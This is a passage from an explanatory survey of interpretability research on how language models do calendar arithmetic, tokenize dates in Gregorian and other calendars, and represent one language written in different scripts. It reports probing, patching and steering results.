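| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | Last digit 4 |

The answer could still be 4, 14, 24 or any other number ending in 4. The circle with period 100 narrows it to 14, because 21.6 and 28.8 degrees add up to 50.4, the angle of 14. On that circle 14 and 15 are 3.6 degrees apart, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. The long period therefore gives the approximate size of the answer, and the short periods make the answer precise.

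Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. The helix for the sum accounted for less of the behaviour of Llama than of the other two models. They suspect this is because Llama has a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the hidden state.

### Where Llama combines the month and the number

A model could therefore answer the question about August in two ways. It could rotate around the months directly to February, or it could use decimal addition to get 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses decimal addition.

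Researchers asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When the number to add was at most one full cycle, Llama answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. For all numbers up to two cycles, accuracy fell to 65% for months and 71% for both weekdays and hours.

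Llama's errors are evidence against the idea that it answers by rotating around a circle of months. With the months numbered from 1 to 12, it made no mistakes when the starting month plus the number of months added was 12 or less, but its accuracy was only 55% when the sum was higher. If it were using rotation, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. However, training text may contain fewer examples that cross the end of the year, so the errors alone don't rule out rotation.

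The researchers then looked for where Llama combines the month with the number. For each layer, they trained a method to find a few directions in the hidden state (eight for months) that carry one part of the question. Patching along the right directions should change only that part. For example, patching the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

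Patching at the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP of layer 18, worked in 93% of tests for the month and 97% for the number. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, but patching the answer itself worked in 85% of tests. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition showed the same pattern, although the two inputs were harder to separate in ordinary addition. The MLP of layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

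If the model found the answer by rotating around a circle of months, the answer should lie on that circle when the model computes it. Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues and found a circle at the token for the month in the question. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The probe examined only the top five principal components, so it could have missed a circle in the other components. But the late appearance would explain why Wurgaft and colleagues could steer the answer smoothly around a circle at layer 28.

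### Exchanging sums and months

Patching between the two kinds of question provides more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama on "6 + 8 =" and patched the part of the hidden state that carries the sum into a question about months. Patching at layer 18 made the model answer February. Across sums up to 24, the patches produced the predicted month about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly on its own. The success rate was at least 40% for weekdays and hours too.

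Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, made Llama answer 14. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of these patches produced either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month.

Patching also produced different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as sums of 3 and 15, which both lead to March. This is the best evidence against rotation around twelve months, which would have erased the difference.

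Llama's hidden state can contain the correct sum even when the model gives the wrong month. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. Llama gets this question wrong, but patching its hidden state into an addition prompt gives 30. When Llama answered a month question incorrectly, patching gave the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of its errors therefore arise when it converts the sum into a month.

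Llama does not seem to make this conversion with a general method for finding remainders. It did worse when the researchers asked directly for the remainder after dividing by 12, and Engels and colleagues had found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also fail at plain modular addition. Llama may have learned separately that 14 corresponds to February and 15 to March, but Feucht and colleagues did not study this step.

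Patching from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 ranked higher. The extra 100 is a by-product of the decimal circles. Since 100 is a multiple of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the numbers 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle with one of these periods. Telling them apart requires some record of overall size. The researchers suggest that Llama leaves out the hundreds in calendar questions because these questions never require them.

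### Steering with probes for addition

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on addition prompts alone to read the angle of a sum on each decimal circle. They then used the directions these probes found to steer the answers to calendar questions. For example, the answer to "What is four months after March?" is July, since 3 + 4 = 7, so steering the sum towards 6 should change the answer to June. On average across all prompts, steering shifted probability towards the intended month, weekday or hour.

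The probes were trained without any calendar questions, so they could not have picked up a pattern that exists only in those questions. But the researchers had to steer strongly, setting the distance from the centre of each circle to ten times its normal value, and results still varied between prompts. Steering worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

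A stronger push alone would not produce the intended month, so the success shows that the angles matter. But the need for such a strong push suggests that other information in the hidden state, or later layers, can override the angles.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To find what computes the sum, the researchers looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose output points along the directions that represent the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. Each responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output lies mostly on the circle with the same period. Sixteen of these neurons met the same criterion for months and fifteen for weekdays.

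One neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to seven months after June (6 + 7 = 13), seven hours after 06:00 (6 + 7 = 13) and seventeen hours after 16:00 (16 + 17 = 33). All three sums end in 3, although 13 and 33 stand for different months and different times of day.

The neurons also suggest how Llama might combine the two angles, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a value that depends mainly on the starting hour by one that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The angle-addition identities require products of this kind, but Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons compute those identities exactly.

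They then set the outputs of these neurons to zero and, in a separate test, did the same to all the other neurons in the same MLP. The table gives accuracy for numbers up to one full cycle. Its baselines differ slightly from the accuracies above.

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in that MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
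| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of that MLP's contribution to these tasks. But accuracy without them stays well above chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answers.

Of the two neurons with period 2, one responds when the sum is odd and the other when it is even. Removing just these two neurons shifted probability from the correct month towards its neighbours, which supports the idea that the short periods make the answer precise.

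### The numbering of weekdays

A month or weekday must have a number before another number can be added to it. People often write August as 8 in dates, and hours on the 24-hour clock are already numerals. Weekdays have no settled numbering, since some calendars start the week on Sunday and others on Monday.

The results for weekdays are less clear. When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekday questions into addition, the sums were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results and acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

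Llama clearly uses the same neurons for weekdays, since removing them greatly lowers accuracy. But the evidence that it adds ordinary whole numbers is stronger for months and hours.

### Other wordings and other models

Llama's accuracy also depends on the wording of the question. It fell from 81% to 51% when the question was about a birthday in a given number of months, and to 19% when it was about a pregnant woman's due date. Removing the 28 neurons lowered these figures to 34% and 13%, so the neurons are not specific to one prompt. The study covers only adding forwards, not questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

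All of these results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) provide some related evidence. They found that some attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention step, turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

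In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the representations of "2", "32", "twelve" and "February" share a feature for a last digit of 2. A probe trained to read the last digit from numerals was also right for 94 of 102 items from other sequences, including months, weekdays and letters. So Llama 3.1 8B is not the only model that represents months with decimal features. If the pattern holds throughout, December, the twelfth month, shares a feature with February, although they are two months apart. But finding the next item is simpler than adding fourteen months, so these results don't show that the other models add the same way.

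Larger models may well use another method. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that models of different sizes could learn different algorithms, and that a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits needs extra steps to combine the digits.

For newer models, the available evidence concerns answers rather than internal representations. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests models on harder questions about dates and times, such as what the clock shows one minute after 1:59 AM when daylight saving time begins (3:00 AM). OpenAI's GPT-5-nano got 77% of 1,000 computer-generated questions exactly right and 73% of 500 written to sound more natural. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 57% and 58%. Both are small models from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The scores also can't show whether a model computes a decimal sum on the way to its answer.

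Models acting as agents can also avoid the calculation by calling a program. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test environment in which agents can use tools to add days to a date, count the days between two dates and find the day of the week. With such a tool, the model only has to supply the right dates and numbers. A model that writes out its reasoning can convert 14 into February in the text instead of within its layers.

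### What base twelve would change

Llama 3.1 8B relies partly on base ten to answer calendar questions. The question "What month is six months after August?" contains no numerals, and ten has no special role in a year of twelve months, but the model answers it using circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The circle of months is present at the start of the computation and again near the end, but the addition in between uses base ten.

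The mismatch between ten and twelve may also explain why the conversion is difficult for Llama. People who counted in twelves would write fourteen as 12, meaning one twelve and two units. The last digit would identify February, the second month. A model trained on their text might therefore make fewer mistakes when a sum passes the end of the year. It should have no such advantage with weekdays, because seven does not divide twelve.

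## Dates in Gregorian and other calendars

People use several conventions to date the same day. The Gregorian date 10 October 2034 is 27 Rajab 1456 in the Islamic (Hijri) calendar and the 28th day of the eighth month in the Chinese lunar calendar, in a year named Jia Yin. Japan counts years from the start of each emperor's era, so the same day will be 10 October of Reiwa 16 there if the current era lasts until then.

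The table shows how the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 models splits each date. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokens for the first two dates. The other two rows are inferred from how the tokenizer splits similar dates in Chinese characters, and the era name 令和 (Reiwa) could take one token or two.

| Calendar | Written date | Tokens |
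|---|---|---|
| Gregorian | October 10, 2034 | October / 1 / 0 / , / 2 / 0 / 3 / 4 |
| Hijri | 27 Rajab 1456 AH | 2 / 7 / Raj / ab / 1 / 4 / 5 / 6 / AH |
| Chinese lunar | 甲寅年八月廿八 | 甲 / 寅 / 年 / 八 / 月 / 廿 / 八 |
| Japanese era | 令和16年10月10日 | 令和 / 1 / 6 / 年 / 1 / 0 / 月 / 1 / 0 / 日 |

The Japanese calendar keeps the Gregorian months and days and renumbers only the years, so it comes closest to a pure change of notation. The Hijri and Chinese calendars divide time differently as well as writing dates differently, because their months follow the moon.

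### How date fragmentation is scored

A date is fragmented if the tokenizer's cuts don't match its year, month and day. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measured this by comparing a model's tokens with those of a simple program that cuts only between the parts:

$$F = 0.10\,s + 0.10\,d + 0.05\,(N - N_b) + 0.30\,\theta .$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the tokenizer splits a year, month or day, and $d$ is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. $N$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of tokens from the model and from the program. The last term, $\theta$, is 0 if the two sets of tokens are identical and 1 if they have none in common.

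For example, 27 October 1606 can be written as 10271606. The program cuts it into 10, 27 and 1606, while Llama 3 cuts it into 102, 716 and 06. Llama 3 gets 0.10 for splitting the parts of the date and 0.30 for sharing no tokens with the program, so its score is 0.40. Nothing is added for a lost separator, because the date has none, or for the number of tokens, because both use three.

Gemma splits the same string into eight single digits and gets a higher, and therefore worse, score of 0.55. Yet Llama's token 102 combines digits from the month and the day, and its token 716 combines digits from the day and the year, which can't happen with single-digit tokens. Single digits also tend to help with arithmetic, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the input is harder to use.

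The 2026 version keeps the four terms but changes the weights to 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. To set them, Bhatia and colleagues had five graduate students rate 100 tokenized dates from 1 to 5. The new score has a rank correlation of 0.89 with these ratings, but the raters' instructions gave single digits as an example of high fragmentation, which partly produced the agreement. The score also depends on format. Gemma gets 0.53 for "October 10, 2034" and 0.75 for "10 October 2034", although it splits the month and the numbers the same way in both.

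Models don't always fragment dates from other calendars more than Gregorian dates. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models listed fragment lunar dates more, and Llama 3's fragmentation score rises from 0.16 to 0.60. In English, only three GPT models fragment Hijri dates more.

### What predicts accuracy in five languages

Bhatia and colleagues then tested 20 models, most of them open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They took 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, and translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They wrote the dates in four formats per language, for a total of 15,000 questions.

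Only three formats, one each in Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, involve a non-Gregorian calendar, and together they account for 2,250 questions. The Hausa format may not be fully Hijri, since the paper's appendix describes it as Islamic month names with the Gregorian year. The published accuracies combine all the formats, so they are more useful for comparing languages than calendars.

GPT-4o had the highest average score, 62.7%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% in English to 41.3% in Hausa, and Qwen 3 4B from 54.7% to 9.0%. Some low scores may have little to do with dates. Qwen 3 14B averaged only 16.8%, far below the smaller Qwen 3 model's 41.5%, which suggests a problem with the answer format.

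To examine the models' internal representations, the researchers took dates from each year between 1990 and 2024, written in three Gregorian formats, and averaged the hidden states for each year. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the year. Their measure of linearity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_y (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum_y (y - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted year and $\bar y$ is the average year. A score of 1 means that the probe reads every year exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always answering 2007. The years need not lie on a straight line. The open curve described earlier could also score well, as long as the years rise steadily along some direction.

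As with the probes for final digits, the score is informative only if Bhatia and colleagues tested the probe on held-out years or constrained it in some other way. They don't describe doing either, though the scores differ between models.

They found that fragmentation and linearity matter in different languages. The table gives correlations across models.

| Language | Web text | Fragmentation with accuracy on date arithmetic | Linearity with average accuracy |
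|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| German | 66 GB | weak | 0.44 |
| Chinese | 47 GB | weak | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | −0.97 | 0.10 |

A regression on 285,000 individual answers from 19 models showed the same pattern. The coefficient for fragmentation was −0.126 per standard deviation in Arabic and Hausa, which the study treats as low-resource languages. In the other three languages, the coefficient was 0.009 for fragmentation and 0.087 for linearity.

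Although there are 285,000 answers, there is only one linearity value for each model in each language, which limits the evidence. The division into two groups is also rough, since Arabic has far more text than Hausa and not much less than Chinese.

The correlations also don't show that fragmentation causes the errors. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from text, so it has fewer whole words for languages that were rare in that text. Gemma has a single token for "October" but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into three. Poor accuracy in Hausa could come from the split or from the lack of Hausa text that led to it. Training two models on the same text, one of them with a tokenizer that keeps Hausa month names whole, would separate the two causes.

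The measure of linearity uses only Gregorian dates, so it can't show how any of these models represents Hijri or lunar ones.

### Converting dates, with and without tools

In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) tested conversion between calendars directly, but examined only the models' answers. Each question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for a date in another, such as the date ten days later or the date of a festival three years from now. One of the two calendars is always Gregorian, and the other is Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian or Shaka (an Indian calendar).

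Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% on 37,380 questions set between 1960 and 2060. This average overstates their ability, because the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was yes, so a model that always answered yes would get all of them right. The models scored about 19 percentage points higher on these questions than on those that asked for a date.

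All six models did better when they started from a Gregorian date, by 4 to 17 points. Miao and colleagues suggest that web text more often gives conversions in this direction. But a model that starts from a Gregorian date can also add the ten days before it converts, while one that starts from an Islamic date and adds the days first has to know whether the month has 29 or 30 days. Testing conversions with no days to add would show whether the asymmetry lies in the conversion itself.

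Accuracy also dropped sharply for future dates. This is what one would expect if the models partly recall published conversions instead of calculating them.

Access to a conversion function removes most of the errors, while web search barely helps. When GPT-4o could write code that called the function, it got 95.3% right, compared with 59.3% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 without it. The same function had produced the answer key, so this mainly shows that GPT-4o can call it properly.

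*Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a system for answering questions about Islam, also leaves Hijri conversions to a rule-based program. It warns users that the date can differ by a day between regions because it depends on local moon sightings. Neither tool changes the model's parameters, so accurate answers from such a system are not evidence of how the model itself represents dates.

There are few results for newer models. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on puzzles that combine historical facts with calendar clues, including Chinese zodiac years. GPT-5 solved 55.3% without tools and 84.7% when explicit dates replaced the facts, so recalling history accounted for much of the difficulty. A code interpreter lowered its score on the original puzzles.

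*Not All Time Is Gregorian*, a benchmark covering five non-Gregorian calendars, reports that current models don't reason reliably in them. *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, from November 2026, leaves such calendars to future work. All of this evidence is behavioural, and none of it covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Japanese eras

In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) compared five Japanese-centric models with four English-centric ones, all open and with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The Japanese-centric models received prompts in Japanese and the English-centric ones in English, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

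The Japanese-centric models and the two larger ones converted years almost perfectly for every era tested, from 1868 to 2019. The English-centric models varied widely in accuracy.

Adding ten years across a change of era was much harder. Ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7. One method is to convert Heisei 27 to 2015, add ten to get 2025, and count from 2019, which is Reiwa 1. Another is to add 10 to 27 to get 37, then subtract 30. Subtracting 31, the number of the last Heisei year, gives the wrong answer because Heisei 31 and Reiwa 1 are both 2019. Many answers, especially from the English-centric models, were off by one year.

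The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b scored 99% on the change from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% on the previous change, in 1989. The English-centric models scored close to zero even on these two. All nine smaller models did badly on the changes of 1912 and 1926, and DeepSeek-V3 struggled with them too.

Sasaki and colleagues counted how often each year appears in the public training text of llm-jp-3-13b. The model's accuracy correlated at 0.996 with the frequency of years in the later era. This correlation is based on only four changes of era, but it suggests that the model had seen too few of the older dates.

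They also asked the models for the birth years of 1,200 Japanese people. Every model did better with Gregorian years. The Japanese-centric models sometimes gave a Gregorian year even after three examples that used Japanese calendar years.

### A Gregorian default or too little text

These errors could mean that the models default to the Gregorian calendar, converting other dates to it internally and making mistakes when converting back. Or the models may have seen too little text that uses the other calendar. Both could be true, since the mix of training text could produce such a default.

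The birth-year results show a preference for Gregorian answers, but they don't show that the models always derive the Japanese year from the Gregorian one. If they did, a model that gets someone's Japanese birth year right should nearly always get the Gregorian year right too. Among the people whose Japanese birth year they got right, some Japanese-centric models also gave the correct Gregorian year for over 80%, but others did for only about half.

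The arithmetic results also count somewhat against the idea that models use Gregorian years by default. The Japanese-centric models can convert Meiji 42 to 1909, and 1919 to Taisho 8, almost perfectly. To add ten years to Meiji 42 using Gregorian years, they would only need to add ten between these two conversions, but they mostly failed when the sum crossed from Meiji to Taisho. They may be unable to carry out all three steps before they have to answer, though.

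Individual mistakes don't show whether a model adds in era years or converts to Gregorian ones first. A common wrong answer was "Heisei 37", a year that never existed. A model could get it by adding 27 and 10, or by converting to 2025 and then converting back with the rule for the wrong era. The date could also have appeared in training text from before 2019, when nobody could be sure when the era would end.

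Neither Sasaki and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues examined hidden states. The closest evidence on how models represent dates internally comes from *Date Fragments*, which trained probes on four Qwen 2.5 models to tell whether two differently written Gregorian dates were the same day. For dates from 1600 to 2010, the probe reached 80% accuracy by layer 4 of 28 in the model with 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion, it reached that accuracy by layer 12 of 24.

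For dates from 2010 to 2025, the larger model did not reach 80% until layer 17, and the smallest never did. The study's explanation is that the "20" at the start of these years is split unevenly, but Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token. Running the same test on pairs such as Heisei 27 and 2015 would show whether a model also matches equivalent years across calendars.

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) used the logit lens, a method that could detect a Gregorian default more directly. It applies a model's final output step to an earlier hidden state to see which word the model would produce at that point. The researchers asked Llama 2, in Japanese, when the Japanese school year begins. The middle layers favoured September, when the US school year begins, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. The Japanese-English model LLM-jp did not show this intermediate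 preference for September.

This example is about school customs rather than calendars, but if a model's middle layers favoured 2025 before it answered "Reiwa 7", that would suggest the model found the Gregorian year first and then converted it.

Other researchers have deliberately given models a different calendar. Han, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Ticktack*, trained models with 3 to 13 billion parameters further, using the 60-year cycle of the Chinese calendar. They gave each year an angle,

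$$\theta = 6^\circ \times \bigl((\text{year} - 3) \bmod 60\bigr),$$

so that 1974 and 2034, both Jia Yin years, share the angle 306°. Their distance from the centre tells them apart. After this training, the models' representations of sentences clustered by year. Since the training explicitly rewarded such clusters, it shows that the geometry can follow another calendar, but not that Chinese text alone would produce it.

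On a Chinese history test, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 32.6% to 65.3%, but was only 24.1% after ordinary training on the same material. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the two methods produced almost equal scores, 67.6% and 67.3%. Han and colleagues didn't try a cycle of another length, such as 50 years, so the gains can't be credited to the Chinese calendar in particular.

Patching could test whether a model uses Gregorian years to do arithmetic on Japanese era dates, much as Feucht and colleagues used it to show that Llama adds months as numbers. Researchers would train a probe for the year only on Gregorian prompts. They would then run the model on "Ten years after 2017 is", take the part of the hidden state that the probe identifies, and patch it into "Ten years after Heisei 27 is". If the model uses Gregorian years, its answer should change from Reiwa 7 (2025) to Reiwa 9 (2027).

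If the answer stayed the same, the probe might just have found the wrong directions. A second probe, trained on Japanese years, would help check this. If patching from "Heisei 29" with that probe produced Reiwa 9, the model would seem to represent the two calendars separately.

To test the effect of thin data, researchers could train a model further on text with many more dates from the Meiji and Taisho eras, then repeat both the questions and the patching. If the errors disappeared but the Gregorian patch still worked, the model would have kept its default and only learned to convert back correctly. Three of the Japanese-centric models that Sasaki and colleagues tested are older models that developers trained further on Japanese text. Comparing each with its original would be an easier first step, though the extra training changed much more than the dates.

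## The same language written in different scripts

Hindi speakers write the word for "book" as किताब in Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi, and often as "kitaab" when they type in Latin letters. Converting a sentence from one script to the other changes only its spelling, not its words or grammar, so script is a cleaner test of notation than the Hijri calendar.

Serbian comes closest to the ideal case of one language in two scripts, because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts between them almost without loss. In other languages, romanization (converting text to Latin letters) can lose information. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tested seven models on dialects of Bangla, and the models consistently did worse with romanized text. Rules for converting that text back to Bangla script got 14% to 21% of the characters wrong, and the models did no better on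 the converted text.

Changing the script also changes the tokens completely, and often how many there are. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer on eight languages and found that Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam took about three times as many tokens in their own scripts as in Latin letters. Romanized Bangla also needs fewer tokens than Bangla script, so token counts alone can't explain why models read it less well, but they do seem to contribute. In four open models fine-tuned on the Bangla tasks, the gap between scripts was larger for sentences that romanization split into relatively more tokens.

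Different tokens have different embeddings, so the two versions of a sentence necessarily start with different representations. Testing whether they still differ in later layers is more informative, because by then the model has had a chance to recognise the words.

### Units that respond to one script

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for units that respond mainly to one language, then checked whether the same units respond when that language is written in a different script. The units were neurons in MLP layers and features found by sparse autoencoders. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, with checks on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

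For each unit, the researchers measured $P_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the unit is active. They then computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{P_k}{\sum_m P_m}.$$

The romanization experiment covered eleven languages. A neuron that is equally active in all of them has an entropy of log 11, or 2.40, and one active only in Hindi has an entropy of 0. Among the neurons that were often active in at least one language, the researchers kept those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the total.

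They applied this procedure to text from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, and then to romanized versions of that text. They compared the two sets of units by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 100 units with a similarity of 0.3 share about 46 units.

The similarity between native-script and romanized units was typically below 0.3, except in Spanish, which already uses Latin letters. Even removing the accent marks from romanized Hindi changed most of the units. The similarity between romanized and English units was close to zero, so the models do not seem to treat romanized Hindi as a kind of English. The method partly guarantees this result, though, because it selects units that separate languages. The similarity between English and Spanish units would be a useful baseline.

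The method also favours units that detect scripts. Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, so a unit that responds equally to these two languages and no others has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. A unit that responds to Hindi words in any script, but is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other ten languages, has an entropy of 0.96, so it ranks below the Devanagari detector. In the romanized run, every language is written in Latin letters, so the Devanagari detector has nothing to respond to. Low similarity therefore shows that the most selective units depend on script, but it doesn't show that most of the model's representation does.

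Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, with similarities of around 0.6 and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Some of the highest scores were for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. If the program shuffled at spaces, it would have left these sentences almost unchanged, so the scores may overstate how stable the units were. But the units were also stable for Korean and Russian, which do use spaces. Shuffling also keeps nearly all the tokens, so the difference from romanization may be due to tokens as much as letters.

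In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity between scripts for neurons rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, then fell again, while for sparse features it stayed low throughout. This is some evidence that the separation between scripts lasts well beyond the embeddings.

Linear probes also recovered more information about a language's grammar and sound system from deeper layers, and the most from the units that native and romanized text share. This evidence is weak because the probes had only one data point per language.

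Verma and colleagues conclude that the separation persists in larger models, but it also shrinks. Average similarity was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. They argue that unfamiliarity with romanized text can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model translates some of it well. Its translation scores from romanized text and native script were 0.67 and 0.75 for Russian, 0.42 and 0.72 for Hindi, and 0.14 and 0.67 for Japanese. These scores support the argument for Russian, but the model translates romanized Japanese so poorly that unfamiliarity could explain why the two versions activate different units.

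### Which units affect the output

To test which units matter when a model generates text, the researchers changed the units' activations and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In one experiment, they replaced the activations of units found only for native-script Hindi with averages from English text. This multiplied perplexity by 7.7 in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity fell to about a third of its original value, but only because the model often switched to English, which is easier for it to predict. Replacing the units shared by both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5% in either model, but in Gemma 2 2B it more than doubled perplexity for Hindi.

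In another experiment, zeroing the units that survive shuffling multiplied perplexity for Hindi by 2.8 in the 1B model and 4.3 in the 8B model. Zeroing the units that disappear under shuffling had little effect.

The paper's main text concludes that generation depends most on units that don't change when the surface form of the text changes. This fits the shuffling results but not the romanization results from the Llama models, where the units tied to one script mattered most. The two sets of results agree if the important units respond to letters and tokens, which shuffling leaves intact. The 1B model's errors support this reading, because without the units that survive shuffling, it mixed scripts inside words, for example by writing a Devanagari "l" followed by "ockwood". An appendix to the paper also supports this reading, concluding that units related to script matter most.

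### A romanized form on the way to another script

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the script a model writes in. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and the multilingual Aya Expanse (8 and 32 billion). One experiment also included the older Llama 2 (13 billion).

That experiment used the logit lens to read the models' token predictions at layers before the final one. The researchers asked the models to convert about 130 Malayalam words into other scripts. When Llama 2 converted the word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the upper layers favoured "ka", "adu" and "va", which are pieces of the romanized word *kaduva*, before the Devanagari letters appeared. Counting only top predictions with a probability above 0.1, the researchers found romanized pieces in the last ten layers for all five target scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic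 and Greek. According to the survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a 2025 study, also by Saji, had found romanized forms in the middle-to-upper layers of models trained mainly on English.

Gurgurov and colleagues note that the logit lens does not provide direct evidence of causation. The hidden state might represent the word's sound, which the lens can only display as tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer splits Devanagari letters into fragments but has an ordinary token for "ka", so Latin letters may be the easiest way to display the sound. A more direct test would be to change "ka" to "ga" in the hidden state and check whether the Devanagari output changes to match.

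Their interventions instead tested what determines the script of the output. They averaged the hidden states for 900 sentences in each script and used the difference between the averages as a steering direction. Adding it at every layer switched the script of most answers in Hindi and Arabic, usually without much change in meaning. Steering away from Latin letters was more reliable than steering towards them.

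A direction computed from Hindi and Arabic also turned Russian, Greek, Thai and Chinese output into Latin letters. The reverse direction sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic, so it seems to represent "not Latin" rather than any particular script.

To locate the choice more precisely, the researchers patched the outputs of individual attention heads between the native and romanized versions of a prompt. They measured the effect on

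$$m = \log \sum_{t \in \text{native}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{Latin}} e^{z_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the two sums cover tokens that begin with a letter of each script. Raising $m$ by 2 makes native letters about seven times as likely relative to Latin ones. A few heads in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B had effects on this scale. In the other direction, the effects were much smaller and spread over many heads.

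Patching the five most important heads at every step switched all 70 test answers from romanized Hindi to Devanagari. Patching them only at the first step switched 36%, and patching the top three heads, or five random ones, switched none. From Devanagari to romanized Hindi, patching the same five heads switched 77% of answers when done at every step and 4% when done only at the first. Setting the top ten heads to zero switched 20% of Devanagari answers to Latin letters but switched no romanized answers to Devanagari. The researchers take this as evidence that Latin letters are the model's default, although the other 80% of Devanagari answers didn't change script.

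Attention heads identified using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the five other languages tested, including Russian and Greek. The effects were weaker in Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because more heads share the task. The patches sometimes changed more than the script. In one published example, a story in Marathi came out in Hindi, written in Latin letters.

### Separate scripts and a shared route

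Verma and colleagues emphasise separation between scripts, while Gurgurov and colleagues emphasise a shared route through Latin letters. Most of the apparent conflict arises because they count different things. By design, the entropy method excludes units that respond to a meaning in every language, which are the units that two versions of a sentence are most likely to share.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared Latin and Cyrillic versions of 30 Serbian sentences in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The study counted all the sparse features active at the last token of each sentence. It reports that the two versions share no tokens but have similar token counts.

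| Sentences compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in the two scripts | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase in different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. From the smallest model to the largest, similarity between the same sentence in the two scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while similarity between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

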